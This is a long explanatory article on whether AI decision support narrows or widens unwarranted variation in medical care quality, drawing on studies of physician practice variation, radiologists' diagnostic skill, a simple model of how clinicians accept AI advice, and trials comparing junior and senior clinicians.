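# Will AI decision support narrow or widen variation in the quality of medical care?

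## What is unwarranted variation in medical care, and how large is it?

Unwarranted variation in medical care is variation that patients' illness, needs or preferences do not explain. It is part of medical practice variation, the tendency of doctors, clinics and regions to treat similar patients differently, which researchers have found in nearly every field of medicine. Some practice variation is warranted because it follows from differences in patients' conditions or wishes. For example, two women with the same early breast cancer may choose different operations because one minds losing a breast more than she minds radiotherapy.

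Quality of care is the degree to which care improves patients' chances of a good outcome and agrees with current medical knowledge. Researchers measure it by process, such as whether a patient with diabetes got the yearly kidney test, or by outcome, such as whether a patient came back to the hospital with pneumonia after being sent home. Quality can vary between clinicians, clinics, countries or groups of patients, and a change that closes one of these gaps may not close another.

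AI decision support has revived interest in the problem. This software learns from data and gives a clinician a finding, a risk estimate or a recommendation about a patient. If every doctor can consult the same software, a patient's care might depend less on which doctor is on duty. But it might depend more on whether the clinic has the software, or on whether the doctor knows when to overrule it. Much depends on how large the gaps in care are and what causes them, and physicians and economists studied both questions long before AI.

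### From tonsillectomy to the Dartmouth Atlas

In 1938, the English physician J. Alison Glover compared rates of tonsillectomy in children and found large differences that medical need could not explain. The most likely reason was that doctors disagreed about which children the operation helped and had little good evidence to settle the question.

Four decades later the American physician John Wennberg returned to the subject in Vermont, where he was responsible for planning the state's health services. He and Alan Gittelsohn divided the state into 13 areas, each a group of towns whose residents mostly used the same hospital. They expected to find places that lacked care. Instead, in 1973, they reported large differences in admissions, operations and spending across a small and fairly uniform state, with no matching differences in need. Their method, small-area analysis, grew into the Dartmouth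 Atlas of Health Care, which from 1996 mapped care across 306 American regions using the records of Medicare, the public insurance scheme for people over 65.

Wennberg (2002), in *Unwarranted variations in healthcare delivery*, sorted care into three categories because the causes of variation and the remedies differ between them. One category, effective care, covers treatments with a proven benefit and no serious trade-off for the patient to weigh. Nearly everyone who is eligible should get it, so variation means that some people go without. Beta blockers after a heart attack are the standard example. Wennberg reported that across the 37 regions with the most highly rated US heart hospitals, the share of ideal candidates who left hospital with the drug ranged from under 40% to 83%.

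Preference-sensitive care covers conditions with two or more acceptable treatments, where the patient should choose between them. In practice, the choice tends to depend on local medical opinion. Boston and New Haven had similar populations and almost the same overall rate of surgery, yet people in New Haven were more than twice as likely to have a coronary bypass, while Bostonians were twice as likely to have surgery on the carotid arteries in the neck.

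Doctors find supply-sensitive care the hardest category to believe in. It consists of visits, tests, referrals and hospital stays whose frequency follows the number of doctors and beds nearby. Doctors fill their appointments, so doubling the number of cardiologists roughly halves the interval between a patient's visits, even if nobody intends it. Among the regions with the most admired hospitals for the elderly, patients in their last six months of life saw specialists fewer than four times in the lowest-use region and 23 times in the highest. Medicare spending per person varied more than twofold across the country after adjustment for age, sex, race, illness and price, and people in the higher-spending regions did not live longer.

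According to Dartmouth Atlas' *Preference-sensitive care*, Americans get too little effective care and too much supply-sensitive care, and local medical opinion strongly influences choices that belong to the patient. These categories matter for AI because only some kinds of care have a "right rate". For effective care, the literature review *Addressing unwarranted variation* explains, the right rate is almost all the patients who need it under evidence-based guidelines. The choice between removing a breast lump and removing the whole breast has no right rate, so a tool that moved every surgeon to the same rate could make care uniform without improving it.

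### Doctors in the same city

Regional averages hide differences between individual doctors. *Physician Practice Pattern Variations in Common Clinical Scenarios* (Song, Kannan and colleagues, 2022) measured these differences using private insurers' claims from 2016 to 2019. It covered 8,788 specialists in seven fields and five American metropolitan areas, and 14 situations in which guidelines gave a clear answer. For each situation, it ranked the doctors within each area by how closely they followed the guidelines and split them into fifths. The table gives the average for the fifth closest to the guidelines and the fifth furthest from them, as a range across the five areas.

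| Care (share of patients) | Guidelines favour | Closest fifth of doctors | Furthest fifth of doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statin for chronic coronary artery disease | more | 54–71% | 31–43% |
| Kidney function test in diabetes | more | 85–93% | 23–70% |
| Polyp found at screening colonoscopy | more | 77–84% | 31–46% |
| Caesarean section in low-risk pregnancy | less | 5–17% | 51–62% |
| Keyhole joint surgery for new hip or knee osteoarthritis | less | 2–3% | 26–31% |
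| Spinal fusion for low back pain | less | 6–23% | 57–79% |

The joint surgery row is the most telling, since several randomised trials have found the knee operation no better than a placebo. A patient with new osteoarthritis had about a 3% chance of surgery with one group of surgeons and nearly a 30% chance with another in the same city. Zirui Song said in *Cause for Concern*, Harvard Medical School's account of the study, that in some situations the best-performing doctors were five to ten times more likely to provide the recommended care than the worst.

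Comparing the doctors with the best and worst results exaggerates the gap between them, because some doctors land at the bottom by bad luck. To reduce this problem, Song and colleagues excluded doctors with fewer than ten relevant patients and used a statistical model that pulls less certain estimates towards the local average. Adjusting for patients' age, sex, diagnoses and neighbourhood wealth hardly changed the gaps.

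Claims do not record what patients wanted or how much pain they were in, so the totals probably include some warranted variation. The study may also credit or blame the wrong doctor, since a family doctor may have ordered, or forgotten, the kidney test that it attributes to the endocrinologist. The caesarean and joint surgery gaps look too large to be explained by such errors alone, but the statin gap is more debatable.

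Song and colleagues found larger differences between doctors within an organisation than between organisations, in the one metropolitan area where they knew which organisation each doctor belonged to. If that holds elsewhere, sending patients to a better hospital group would reduce variation less than bringing the doctors within each group closer together. Advice that reaches each doctor at the moment of decision would at least target the larger source of variation.

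### Skill, thresholds, payment and supply

Two doctors may make different decisions about similar patients because one is less skilled at reading the evidence, or because they read it the same way but act on it differently. The right remedy depends on the cause, which is hard to tell from claims data. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021) separates the two causes using 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the US Veterans Health Administration. The X-rays go to whichever radiologist is available, so radiologists at the same place and time see a similar mix of patients. Missed cases come to light because people with untreated pneumonia tend to return. Chan and colleagues counted a miss when a patient went home without a pneumonia diagnosis and received one within the next ten days.

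The radiologist at the 10th percentile diagnosed pneumonia in 8.9% of patients, and the one at the 90th in 12.3%. Miss rates ranged from 0.2% to 1.8%. Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia more often also missed it more often. Differences in skill can explain this pattern. If all radiologists read X-rays equally well and differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more patients would miss fewer cases, because they would send home only the patients with the least suspicious X-rays.

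The review by Currie, MacLeod and Musen (2025), in *Doctor Decision Making and Patient Outcomes*, sets out a model that explains why. Some patients need an intensive treatment and some do not, and the doctor cannot see which is which. The doctor sees a noisy signal, T, that averages +1 for patients who need the treatment and −1 for patients who do not:

T = ±1 + ε/γ

Here ε is random noise and γ is the doctor's diagnostic skill, so greater skill means less noise. The doctor treats whenever T reaches a threshold τ, and the threshold that serves the doctor's own aims best is

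τ = b/γ², with b = ½ [ln(Δ_L/Δ_H) + ln(p_L/p_H)]

Δ_H and Δ_L are the gains the doctor sees in giving the intensive treatment to a patient who needs it and in withholding it from a patient who does not. The doctor expects shares p_H and p_L of patients to be of these two types. A fee for the intensive treatment raises Δ_H and lowers Δ_L, and a large enough fee leads the doctor to treat everyone regardless of the signal.

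A worked example shows how a difference in skill could produce the radiologists' pattern. Chan and colleagues estimated that the average radiologist considers a missed pneumonia 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Suppose two doctors share that view and each see 100 ill patients and 100 healthy ones, but the first has twice the skill of the second (γ = 2 against γ = 1). The formula sets the skilled doctor's threshold at about −0.24 and the other's at about −0.95. The skilled doctor treats 99 of the ill patients and 6 of the healthy ones. The less skilled doctor treats 97 of the ill and 48 of the healthy, and so treats far more people and still misses more illness, even though the two doctors have identical values and identical patients.

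If a uniform rule made the weaker doctor use the stronger one's threshold, unnecessary treatments would fall from 48 to 22, but missed cases would rise from 3 to 11. Patients would be worse off, because a missed case counts as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. Chan and colleagues reached the same result when they simulated a single fixed threshold with their real estimates. Raising skill did far better in their simulation, where lifting the bottom quarter of radiologists to the skill of the 25th percentile cut both kinds of error and beat every threshold rule. Software that helped weak readers see more of what strong readers see would also raise skill, but software that only pushed everyone towards the same diagnosis rate could leave patients worse off, as the fixed threshold did.

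*The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary the three economists wrote for a general audience in Microeconomic Insights, reports that if all radiologists had equal skill, the variation in diagnosis rates would shrink by 39% and the variation in miss rates by 78%. Equal preferences would shrink the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% but would not noticeably change the variation in miss rates. The estimates rely on the near-random assignment of X-rays, which the researchers tested and found good but not perfect, and on assumptions about the shape of the signal. "Skill" here also includes effort and what radiologists learn from colleagues. More skilled radiologists wrote shorter reports and spent longer on them.

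Variation in reading X-rays is unusually easy to study because the radiologist performs no operation, the patient does not choose the radiologist, and mistakes are discovered within days. In most of medicine, habit, money and local supply have more influence. Currie and colleagues describe work by Berndt and colleagues showing that a typical doctor writes two-thirds of antipsychotic prescriptions for a single favourite drug, which differs from doctor to doctor. They also describe how Cutler and colleagues sorted doctors who treat heart attacks into "cowboys", who go beyond the guidelines with aggressive treatment, and "comforters", who prefer palliative care for the very ill. Areas with one standard deviation more cowboys spent 13% more a year, with no difference in survival.

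Badinski and colleagues, cited in the same review, attribute about a third of the regional differences in older Americans' use of care to how intensively local doctors treat, and roughly two-thirds to other factors, such as patients and the supply of beds. *The Hidden Influences*, a 2025 study of 146 physicians, found that patients' characteristics explain 18.9% of the variation in practice patterns, features of the practice 10.2%, doctors' demographic and job characteristics 6.0%, and doctors' psychology (stress from uncertainty, attitude to risk, empathy) only 2.3%. Well over half of the variation remains unexplained, but not all of that is unwarranted, because it includes differences in patients' unrecorded needs.

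### Harm to people who reached care

Most of these figures describe what doctors did. The consequences are harder to count, and the best American numbers concern diagnosis. According to a National Academy of Sciences report cited by Currie and colleagues, diagnostic errors affect 5% of American outpatients each year, contribute to between 6% and 17% of harmful events in hospitals, and lead to 10% of patient deaths. Chan and colleagues cite autopsy research that found such errors contribute to 9% of deaths. These figures cover all diagnostic errors, not only those due to variation among doctors, since even equally skilled doctors would get some diagnoses wrong. Better and more consistent diagnosis could save some of these lives.

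Some of the harm falls unevenly across groups of patients. Among the studies that Currie and colleagues review, Goyal and colleagues found that Black children who came to emergency departments with appendicitis were less likely than others to receive any painkiller. Hill and colleagues studied uninsured patients who entered Florida hospitals through the emergency department, and found that Black patients were 27% less likely to die when their physician was Black. Chandra and Staiger found that women and minority patients on Medicare gained less, on average, from the heart treatments they were less likely to receive, so a lower treatment rate does not by itself prove prejudice. But a smaller benefit does not explain the gap in painkillers for appendicitis. These gaps can exist among a single doctor's patients, so comparing doctors' averages will not reveal them.

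### Guidelines, alerts and the hope for AI

Doctors' organisations have tried to reduce variation with written guidelines since well before AI, but much variation remained in Song's 14 situations, even though guidelines were already in force in every one. The record for tonsillectomy is even longer, and researchers have yet to find evidence that better criteria for the operation reduced the variation Glover described. Song and colleagues note that paying doctors for quality scores has also brought no meaningful or lasting improvement, and has led some doctors to select some patients and avoid others.

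Hospitals then built the guidelines into their computers. The oldest kind of decision support applies fixed rules written by people, such as displaying a reminder if a patient with diabetes has no eye test on record. Wennberg regarded reminder systems as necessary for effective care and could point to projects that had reduced underuse, but in 2002 he judged that these successes had barely affected everyday practice in the United States. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams*, from 2026, similarly reports that clinicians reject guideline advice, sometimes on purpose and sometimes without noticing, and that standard processes can ensure a minimum level of quality only while people keep supervising them.

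AI decision support replaces the hand-written rule with a pattern that software has learned from past cases. It comes in several forms:

- Detection tools mark suspicious areas on an image or a live video, such as a possible tumour on a mammogram or a polyp during a colonoscopy. This is computer-aided detection, or CADe.
- Risk scores turn a patient's records into a probability, for instance that someone on a ward will deteriorate in the next few hours.
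- Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text, answer clinical questions and comment on a doctor's notes.

Handler (2026), in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, reports that AI is already used in everyday care to flag deteriorating patients, help with mammograms and draft notes. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 54 randomised trials, reports results in a favourable direction for 74.1% of them, including 10 of the 14 trials of prediction and decision support. In the disappointing trials, the software often interrupted clinicians with alerts that demanded a response, a problem it shares with older reminders. In one of these trials, by Wright and colleagues, the AI found many more potentially missing diagnoses than usual practice did, but clinicians accepted few of the alerts and the quality of care did not measurably improve.

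Ostrovsky, Haran and Novack (2026) describe the hope that AI would reduce unwarranted variation after decades of standardisation had failed to remove it. The software would give the same answer every time, and in randomised trials it improved clinicians' average performance. The economists' model gives this hope a theoretical basis. In the model, better diagnostic information reduces the variation that comes from skill. It also weakens the influence of a doctor's prior beliefs, since a doctor who can see what is wrong relies less on what most patients turn out to have.

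A fixed version of a detection tool or risk score normally returns the same result for the same input, but LLMs can be less consistent. In an experiment described by Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, researchers gave six commercial models four realistic hospital cases, five times each. The models' recommendations differed from one another, as those of six doctors might have. The researchers were more surprised that the same model often gave different recommendations for the same case, so two doctors who consulted it could come away with different plans.

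## What would count as AI narrowing the variation?

AI narrows variation if it reduces the spread in quality, but trials of medical software usually report the change in the average instead. Suppose three doctors get 50%, 70% and 90% of their diagnoses right, an average of 70%. Three different tools could each raise that average to 75%. With the first, the doctors get 55%, 75% and 95%, and the gap between best and worst stays at 40 points. With the second, they get 50%, 80% and 95%, and the gap grows to 45 points. With the third, they get 65%, 75% and 85%, and the gap falls to 20 points, partly because the best doctor got worse. Anyone who claims that AI narrows variation should therefore report whether the worst doctors improved, the best declined, or both.

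### Within clinics and between them

The usual measure of spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. When doctors work in clinics of equal size, the variance in their quality splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within clinics + variance of the clinics' averages

An AI tool can improve doctors' average accuracy and make the doctors within a clinic equally good, yet increase variation overall. Suppose one clinic's two doctors are right 50% and 70% of the time, and another's are right 60% and 80% of the time. In squared percentage points, the variance is 100 within clinics and 25 between them, for a total of 125. If the better clinic then buys a tool that brings both its doctors to 80%, the variance within clinics halves to 50, but the variance between them rises to 100, so the total grows to 150.

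The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is the share of the variance that belongs to one level, such as hospitals. An ICC of 0 for hospitals means that it makes no difference which hospital a patient enters. Gathara, English and colleagues (2015), in *Exploring sources of variability in adherence to guidelines across hospitals*, calculated ICCs for the care of children in 22 Kenyan hospitals. National policy required an HIV test for every child admitted, but only 12% of the children got one, and the rate ranged from 0% to 47% between hospitals. The hospital ICC was 0.43, and adding individual clinicians to the analysis did not change it. For penicillin doses for pneumonia, by contrast, the ICC was 0.07 for hospitals and 0.26 for hospitals and clinicians together, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 to 0.68 for the combined figure.

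Gathara and colleagues suggest that HIV testing depended on whether hospital leaders enforced the policy, while each clinician had to calculate the penicillin dose from the child's weight. Software that calculated the dose could plausibly reduce the differences in prescribing, but it would do little for the five of the 22 hospitals that tested nobody for HIV.

The share of variation at each level differs from place to place. In the American city where Song and colleagues could compare the two, quality varied more between doctors in the same organisation than between organisations. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Quality of Care in 6 Countries*, which scored clinicians in Eastern Europe and Central Asia on written cases, found differences of up to 20 points between countries and up to 65 points within them. A tool that reached every clinician in one of these countries could narrow the larger gap,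 within the country, while widening the gap between that country and its neighbours.

An ICC is a share of the total variation, so a small one can hide a large gap, and it can change for unexpected reasons. In *Applying an implementation science lens to understand physician-level variation*, 204 hospital doctors accounted for only 5.1% of the variation in how long patients stayed, after adjustment for patients' characteristics, because patients vary so much. Yet the average stay for doctors at the 10th and 90th percentiles differed by 50 to 108 hours, depending on the hospital. *Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis* reports that after Japan published new sepsis guidelines in 2020, the hospitals' share of the variation in use of one blood test, procalcitonin, fell from 53.1% to 47.0%, but their share for another recommendation rose from 42.0% to 50.2%.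 A rising share could mean that hospitals became more different from each other, or that doctors within each hospital became more alike.

### A simple model of advice

A tool's effect on the gap between two clinicians depends on a few quantities. Let q be a clinician's baseline skill, the probability of being right without help. Let m be the probability that the tool is right, and u the share of cases in which the clinician uses it. When the two disagree, the clinician accepts the tool's advice with probability a if the advice is right and b if it is wrong. Assume that clinicians keep any answer the tool agrees with, and that their errors are independent of the tool's, so the tool is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the clinician is.

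The clinician gains a case by being wrong, having a tool that is right, and accepting its advice, which happens with probability (1−q)·m·a. The clinician loses a case by being right, having a tool that is wrong, and accepting its advice anyway, which happens with probability q·(1−m)·b. Hence

aided accuracy = q + u[(1−q)·m·a − q·(1−m)·b]

If the clinician cannot tell right advice from wrong, a and b are the same number, w, and the formula reduces to

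aided accuracy = q + u·w·(m − q)

Each clinician's accuracy then moves a fraction u·w of the way to the tool's. The table uses a tool with m = 0.8 and clinicians who accept half of all contrary advice (w = 0.5), unless otherwise noted.

| Who uses the tool | Weaker clinician | Stronger clinician | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Both, on every case | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
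| Weaker on 20% of cases, stronger on 80% | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.21 |
| Both, on every case, but the weaker accepts all wrong advice | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |

Equal use halves the gap. Unequal use widens it only if the stronger clinician uses the tool more than three times as often as the weaker one, because the weaker clinician is 0.3 below the tool and the stronger only 0.1. Who uses the tool matters more as it improves. With m = 0.95 the distances are 0.45 and 0.25, so the gap widens if the stronger clinician uses the tool more than 1.8 times as often. If the weaker clinician still uses it on 20% of cases and the stronger on 80%, the gap grows from 0.20 to 0.31.

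A clinician who starts at 0.9 and always uses the tool falls to 0.85. If a colleague rises from 0.50 to 0.65 at the same time, the gap between them halves from 0.40 to 0.20, but a quarter of that narrowing comes from worse care for the better doctor's patients. In fact, if two clinicians use a tool equally and accept right and wrong advice at the same rates as each other, the gap between them always shrinks in this model, however bad the tool. Its new size is the old gap multiplied by

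1 − u[m·a + (1−m)·b]

If a tool is right half the time and w = 0.5, the clinician with accuracy 0.5 stays there and the one with accuracy 0.7 drops to 0.6. The gap halves, but neither clinician's patients are better off. Narrowing alone is weak evidence that a tool helps, so a trial has to report what happened to the best clinicians as well as the worst.

People can tell right advice from wrong to some extent. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to a tool that advises on every case. The study covers more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people in ten datasets. Four datasets were medical (two on skin cancer, two on colonoscopy), and the rest covered tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When people disagreed with it, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own correct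 answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

In the model, these rates (m = 0.77, a = 0.34, b = 0.20) shrink any gap by about 31% and raise the point at which advice stops helping from 0.77, the tool's own accuracy, to about 0.85. Someone who is right 80% of the time gains from a tool that is right 77% of the time, because they take its good advice more readily than its bad advice. The rates are averages across very different tasks, so this result shows a mechanism and does not predict what would happen in a clinic.

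Clinicians who follow a tool equally often can still benefit from it unequally. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from the person's own. Three clinicians who are each right half the time on their own (q = 0.5) could use a tool that is right 80% of the time (m = 0.8) on every case, all with a reliance of 0.5. When they disagree with the tool, the first accepts half of its right advice and half of its wrong advice, and reaches an accuracy of 0.65. The second accepts 60% of the right advice and 10% of the wrong, and reaches 0.73. The third accepts 40% of the right and 90% of the wrong, and reaches 0.57. Using the tool has opened a gap of 0.16 between clinicians who were equally accurate without it.

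### Cases that defeat both

The model's least realistic assumption is that errors are independent. Clinicians and tools tend to get the same hard cases wrong. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, trace the problem to a 1986 software experiment by Knight and Leveson. Separate programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and each version went through one million tests. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

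Amoei and colleagues also give an invented example of how a hospital could check how much clinicians' errors overlap with an LLM's. Clinicians are wrong in 9.5% of 1,000 cases and the LLM in 7.5%. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases. Instead, both are wrong in 1.5%, about twice that rate.

Real data show some overlap, but the amount varies:

- Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five LLMs, including GPT-4, on 2,133 written cases. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis in 51% of all cases, but in only 30–38% of the cases that a given LLM had missed.
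- Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues (2024), in *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, tested two AI systems on breast cancers from an Australian screening programme. The systems detected 90% and 87% of the cancers that radiologists had caught, and 83% and 80% of those that two radiologists had missed at an earlier screening.
- Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, gave 150 invented primary care cases to five AI systems and eight physicians. All five systems put the wrong diagnosis first in eight cases, and so did every physician who saw the case in seven of those eight. Only one or two physicians saw each case, and the company that makes one of the systems ran the study.

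In the mammography study, the AI found about four in five of the cancers that two people had missed, so it could still help a lot despite the overlap. The eight cases that every AI system got wrong look more like a shared limit, but eight are too few to measure it.

Overlap between the clinician's errors and the tool's does not change the model's results for clinicians who cannot tell good advice from bad (a = b). When more errors coincide, the tool has fewer chances to correct the clinician and, by the same amount, fewer chances to mislead them, so aided accuracy stays at 0.65 and 0.75 in the example. Overlap does limit how much clinicians who judge advice well can gain. A clinician with an accuracy of 0.7 who always knew when to accept the advice of a tool with an accuracy of 0.8 would reach 0.94 if errors were independent, since both would be wrong in only 6% of cases. If both were wrong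 in 12%, the same clinician could reach at most 0.88. The patients in that 12% would get the same wrong answer from most doctors, so care could look more uniform while patients with unusual illnesses fell further behind everyone else.

Independence can also fail during the consultation. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues. When the LLM answered after the clinician, it repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases, against 3% when it answered first. If an LLM tends to repeat its user's diagnoses, its accuracy m is not fixed. It may give weak clinicians worse advice than strong ones, in which case it would narrow the gap less than the formula predicts.

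The model also leaves out changes in skill over time and differences between kinds of mistake. It holds q fixed, but doctors' skill can change as they use AI. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which proficient AI can split users into more and less skilled groups. A single q also combines diagnostic skill and the decision threshold, which Currie and colleagues treat separately. Two doctors can be equally accurate even if one tends to miss illness and the other tends to treat healthy people, so AI advice could change which patients are harmed without changing either doctor's accuracy.

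### How measurement can mislead

Even a good experiment can show narrowing that did not happen, because of regression to the mean. A common design tests clinicians without the tool, sorts them into weak and strong groups by score, and then compares how much each group improves with it. But a score on a small set of cases is partly luck. If a hundred doctors each have a 70% chance of getting any case right, and each is tested on 20 cases, the bottom fifth will score about 55% on average and the top fifth about 84%. On a second test, both groups will average about 70%. If the researchers gave everyone a useless tool before the second test, it would seem to have raised the weak group's score by 15 percentage points, lowered the strong group's by 14, and removed the gap.

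Real rankings of doctors are noisy enough for this to matter. *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients* ranked 633 American hospital doctors by their patients' average stay in two successive two-year periods. Only 50.8% of the doctors in the fifth with the shortest stays in the later period had been in that fifth in the earlier one. The figure was 56.3% for the fifth with the longest stays. Each doctor had more than 30 admissions in both periods, more cases than some AI experiments give each participant.

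Song and colleagues report the reliability of their scores, meaning the share of the variation in a measure that reflects differences between physicians. For statin prescribing, reliability averaged between 79% and 88% across their five metropolitan areas. At a reliability of 80%, one would expect a fifth of a doctor's apparent shortfall to disappear on remeasurement with no intervention.

The remedy is to measure baseline skill on one set of cases and improvement on another, or to compare weak clinicians with equally weak ones who did not get the tool. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, took the first approach with data on 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, estimating each radiologist's skill for a given patient from their readings of all the other patients. On that measure, the tendency of less accurate radiologists to gain more was small and not quite statistically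 significant at the 5% level (p = 0.052).

Martin's data also illustrate a ceiling effect. The radiologists agreed with an expert panel in 90.1% of judgements without AI and 90.6% with it. A clinician who already scores 98% on a test can gain at most two points, so an easy test will show weak clinicians catching up even if the tool would have helped strong ones just as much on harder cases. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026), a study of students' marks, corrects for both the ceiling, which compresses high scores, and regression to the mean, which pulls lucky ones down.

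When success rates are close to their maximum, whether AI appears to narrow a gap can depend on how the gap is measured. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a randomised experiment outside medicine in which participants had to find the root cause of a problem. Without AI, 49.5% of the less educated participants and 64.7% of the more educated succeeded. With AI, 84.1% and 88.1% did. The gap fell from 15.2 percentage points to 4.0, which looks like strong narrowing.

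The relative gap in failure rates, however, hardly changed. The less educated failed 1.43 times as often as the more educated without AI and 1.34 times as often with it, because both groups failed about two-thirds less often with AI. For a patient, the absolute gap is usually the better guide, because it is the extra chance of a wrong diagnosis from seeing one doctor instead of another. But a hospital that compares its doctors by the ratio of their error rates would find the weaker ones almost as far behind as before.

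Finally, many studies sort clinicians by years of experience because it is easier to record than skill. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested hormone specialists on 82 difficult cases. Among the junior specialists, accuracy rose unevenly with experience. The most experienced of them, with 72 months of practice, put the right diagnosis first in 46% of cases, and those with 36 to 40 months did so in 35% to 41%. One with 26 months did so in only 15%, yet included the right diagnosis among four possibilities in 63%. That doctor often thought of the right diagnosis but failed to rank it first, and might benefit from different advice than a colleague who had never considered the disease.

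In the Kenyan hospitals, clinicians' gender, experience and professional grade did not explain the variation in penicillin dosing, although most of the clinicians were in their first year of work, so their experience differed little. If experience is a poor guide to skill, a trial that finds equal gains for juniors and seniors may have missed a narrowing of the gap between weak and strong clinicians with the same experience.

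## Do weaker clinicians gain more from the same tool?

In the simple model of advice, a tool helps the weaker of two clinicians more if both use it equally often and judge its advice equally well. Studies of writers and programmers have found that the weaker ones gain more, according to the literature review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). Results for clinicians are mixed. Nearly all come from test cases and concern the gap between clinicians, usually juniors and seniors in one specialty.

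*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies with at least 30 clinicians each. The studies examined expertise more often than any other factor. Nine found that AI improved the performance of experts and non-experts by similar amounts, six found that it helped non-experts more, and two found that it helped experts more.

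Counting studies may overstate how often AI helps everyone about equally, because a study can land in the "similar" group if it was too small to detect a difference. A trial with equal numbers of juniors and seniors estimates the difference between their gains half as precisely as the average gain. Detecting a difference as large as the average gain therefore takes four times as many participants as detecting the average gain itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes sixteen times as many.

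Counting significant results can also mislead in the other direction. *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes an experiment in which 106 radiologists and 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors read X-rays with diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human radiologist. With the AI label, the non-radiologists did 5.66% better and the radiologists 3.41% better, but only the first result was statistically significant (p = 0.042). A tally would therefore record an effect only for the non-radiologists. But the two effects differ by just 2.25 points, and the margin of error on that difference is nearly 8 points either way if both estimates were about equally precise.

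The studies in Jackson's review also define "expert" differently. Some used years of experience and others used level of training, so the same trainee could count as a non-expert when compared with specialists and as an expert when compared with medical students. Twelve of the 45 studies used a simulated AI whose advice the researchers controlled, only three used LLMs, and two took place in real clinics. A tally of their results therefore mixes tools that were better than the experts with tools that were not.

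Jackson and colleagues' explanation for the conflict is more useful than their count. In five of the ten studies that measured how clinicians responded to advice, experts accepted it less often than non-experts. The other five found no clear relationship between expertise and acceptance. Reluctant experts reject some good advice as well as some bad advice, so the effect of their reluctance depends, as in the simple model, on how accurate they are compared with the tool.

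### Chest X-rays

In 2024, Yu and colleagues published the most direct challenge to the assumption that AI narrows the gaps between clinicians. They analysed an experiment in which 140 radiologists checked the chest X-rays of 324 patients for 15 kinds of finding, such as a collapsed lung or a fracture. The radiologists gave a probability for each finding, sometimes with access to an AI's probabilities and sometimes without.

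Some radiologists improved with AI and others got worse. Years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging, and earlier use of AI were poor guides to who would benefit, and low accuracy without the tool did not reliably predict a benefit either. Radiologists who were better without AI were generally still better with it.

Yu and colleagues guarded against regression to the mean by measuring baseline skill and gain on separate cases. When they instead used the same cases for both, the weaker radiologists appeared to gain much more. Using the same cases for both may also explain some earlier reports of levelling.

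The tool outperformed roughly 75% of the radiologists, according to *AI and jobs*, so most of them had something to gain from it. But Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), who ran the experiment, found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that its predictions did not improve performance on average, whereas information about the patient's history did. They think this happened because radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, which made agreement with the AI look like stronger evidence than it was.

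The AI also gave no reasons for its predictions, as *'Too many cooks in the kitchen'*, Health Imaging's report on a published reply to Yu and colleagues, notes. A radiologist who disagreed with the AI had only a number to go on. The reply supports Yu and colleagues' view that hospitals may have to fit AI assistance to individual clinicians.

Martin's re-analysis, which used all 227 available radiologists from the same experiment, considered both accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a radiologist's average confidence matches their actual accuracy. The levelling effect was clearer than when only accuracy was considered. Among equally calibrated radiologists, those whose accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained 0.69 percentage points more from AI (p = 0.005), about twice the estimate without calibration. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation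 better calibrated gained 0.49 points more (p = 0.026).

The estimate doubles because the less accurate radiologists also tended to be worse calibrated. They had more mistakes to correct but were worse at knowing when they might be wrong, and the two effects partly cancelled out. Caplin and colleagues, including Martin, had found the same pattern among members of the public who judged whether people in photographs were over 21.

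The X-ray result is fragile, since it is not significant in a subsample of 140 radiologists meant to match the one Yu and colleagues used (p = 0.195). The average radiologist also gained only half a percentage point from AI, so even the clearer levelling effect would have moved weaker radiologists only slightly closer to stronger ones.

### Juniors who caught up

The gap narrowed much more in an experiment with anaesthetists at a hospital in Guangdong, China. Yang, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Bridging the experience gap*, randomly assigned 32 junior doctors to work through 20 written cases either alone or with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese LLM. Those with the LLM wrote their own plan first, then revised it after reading the model's advice. Two senior experts graded the final plans without knowing who had written them. Juniors working alone scored 61.7 out of 100 for accuracy, and those with the LLM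 scored 86.0. Sixteen anaesthetists with more than 15 years' experience scored 91.7 without AI.

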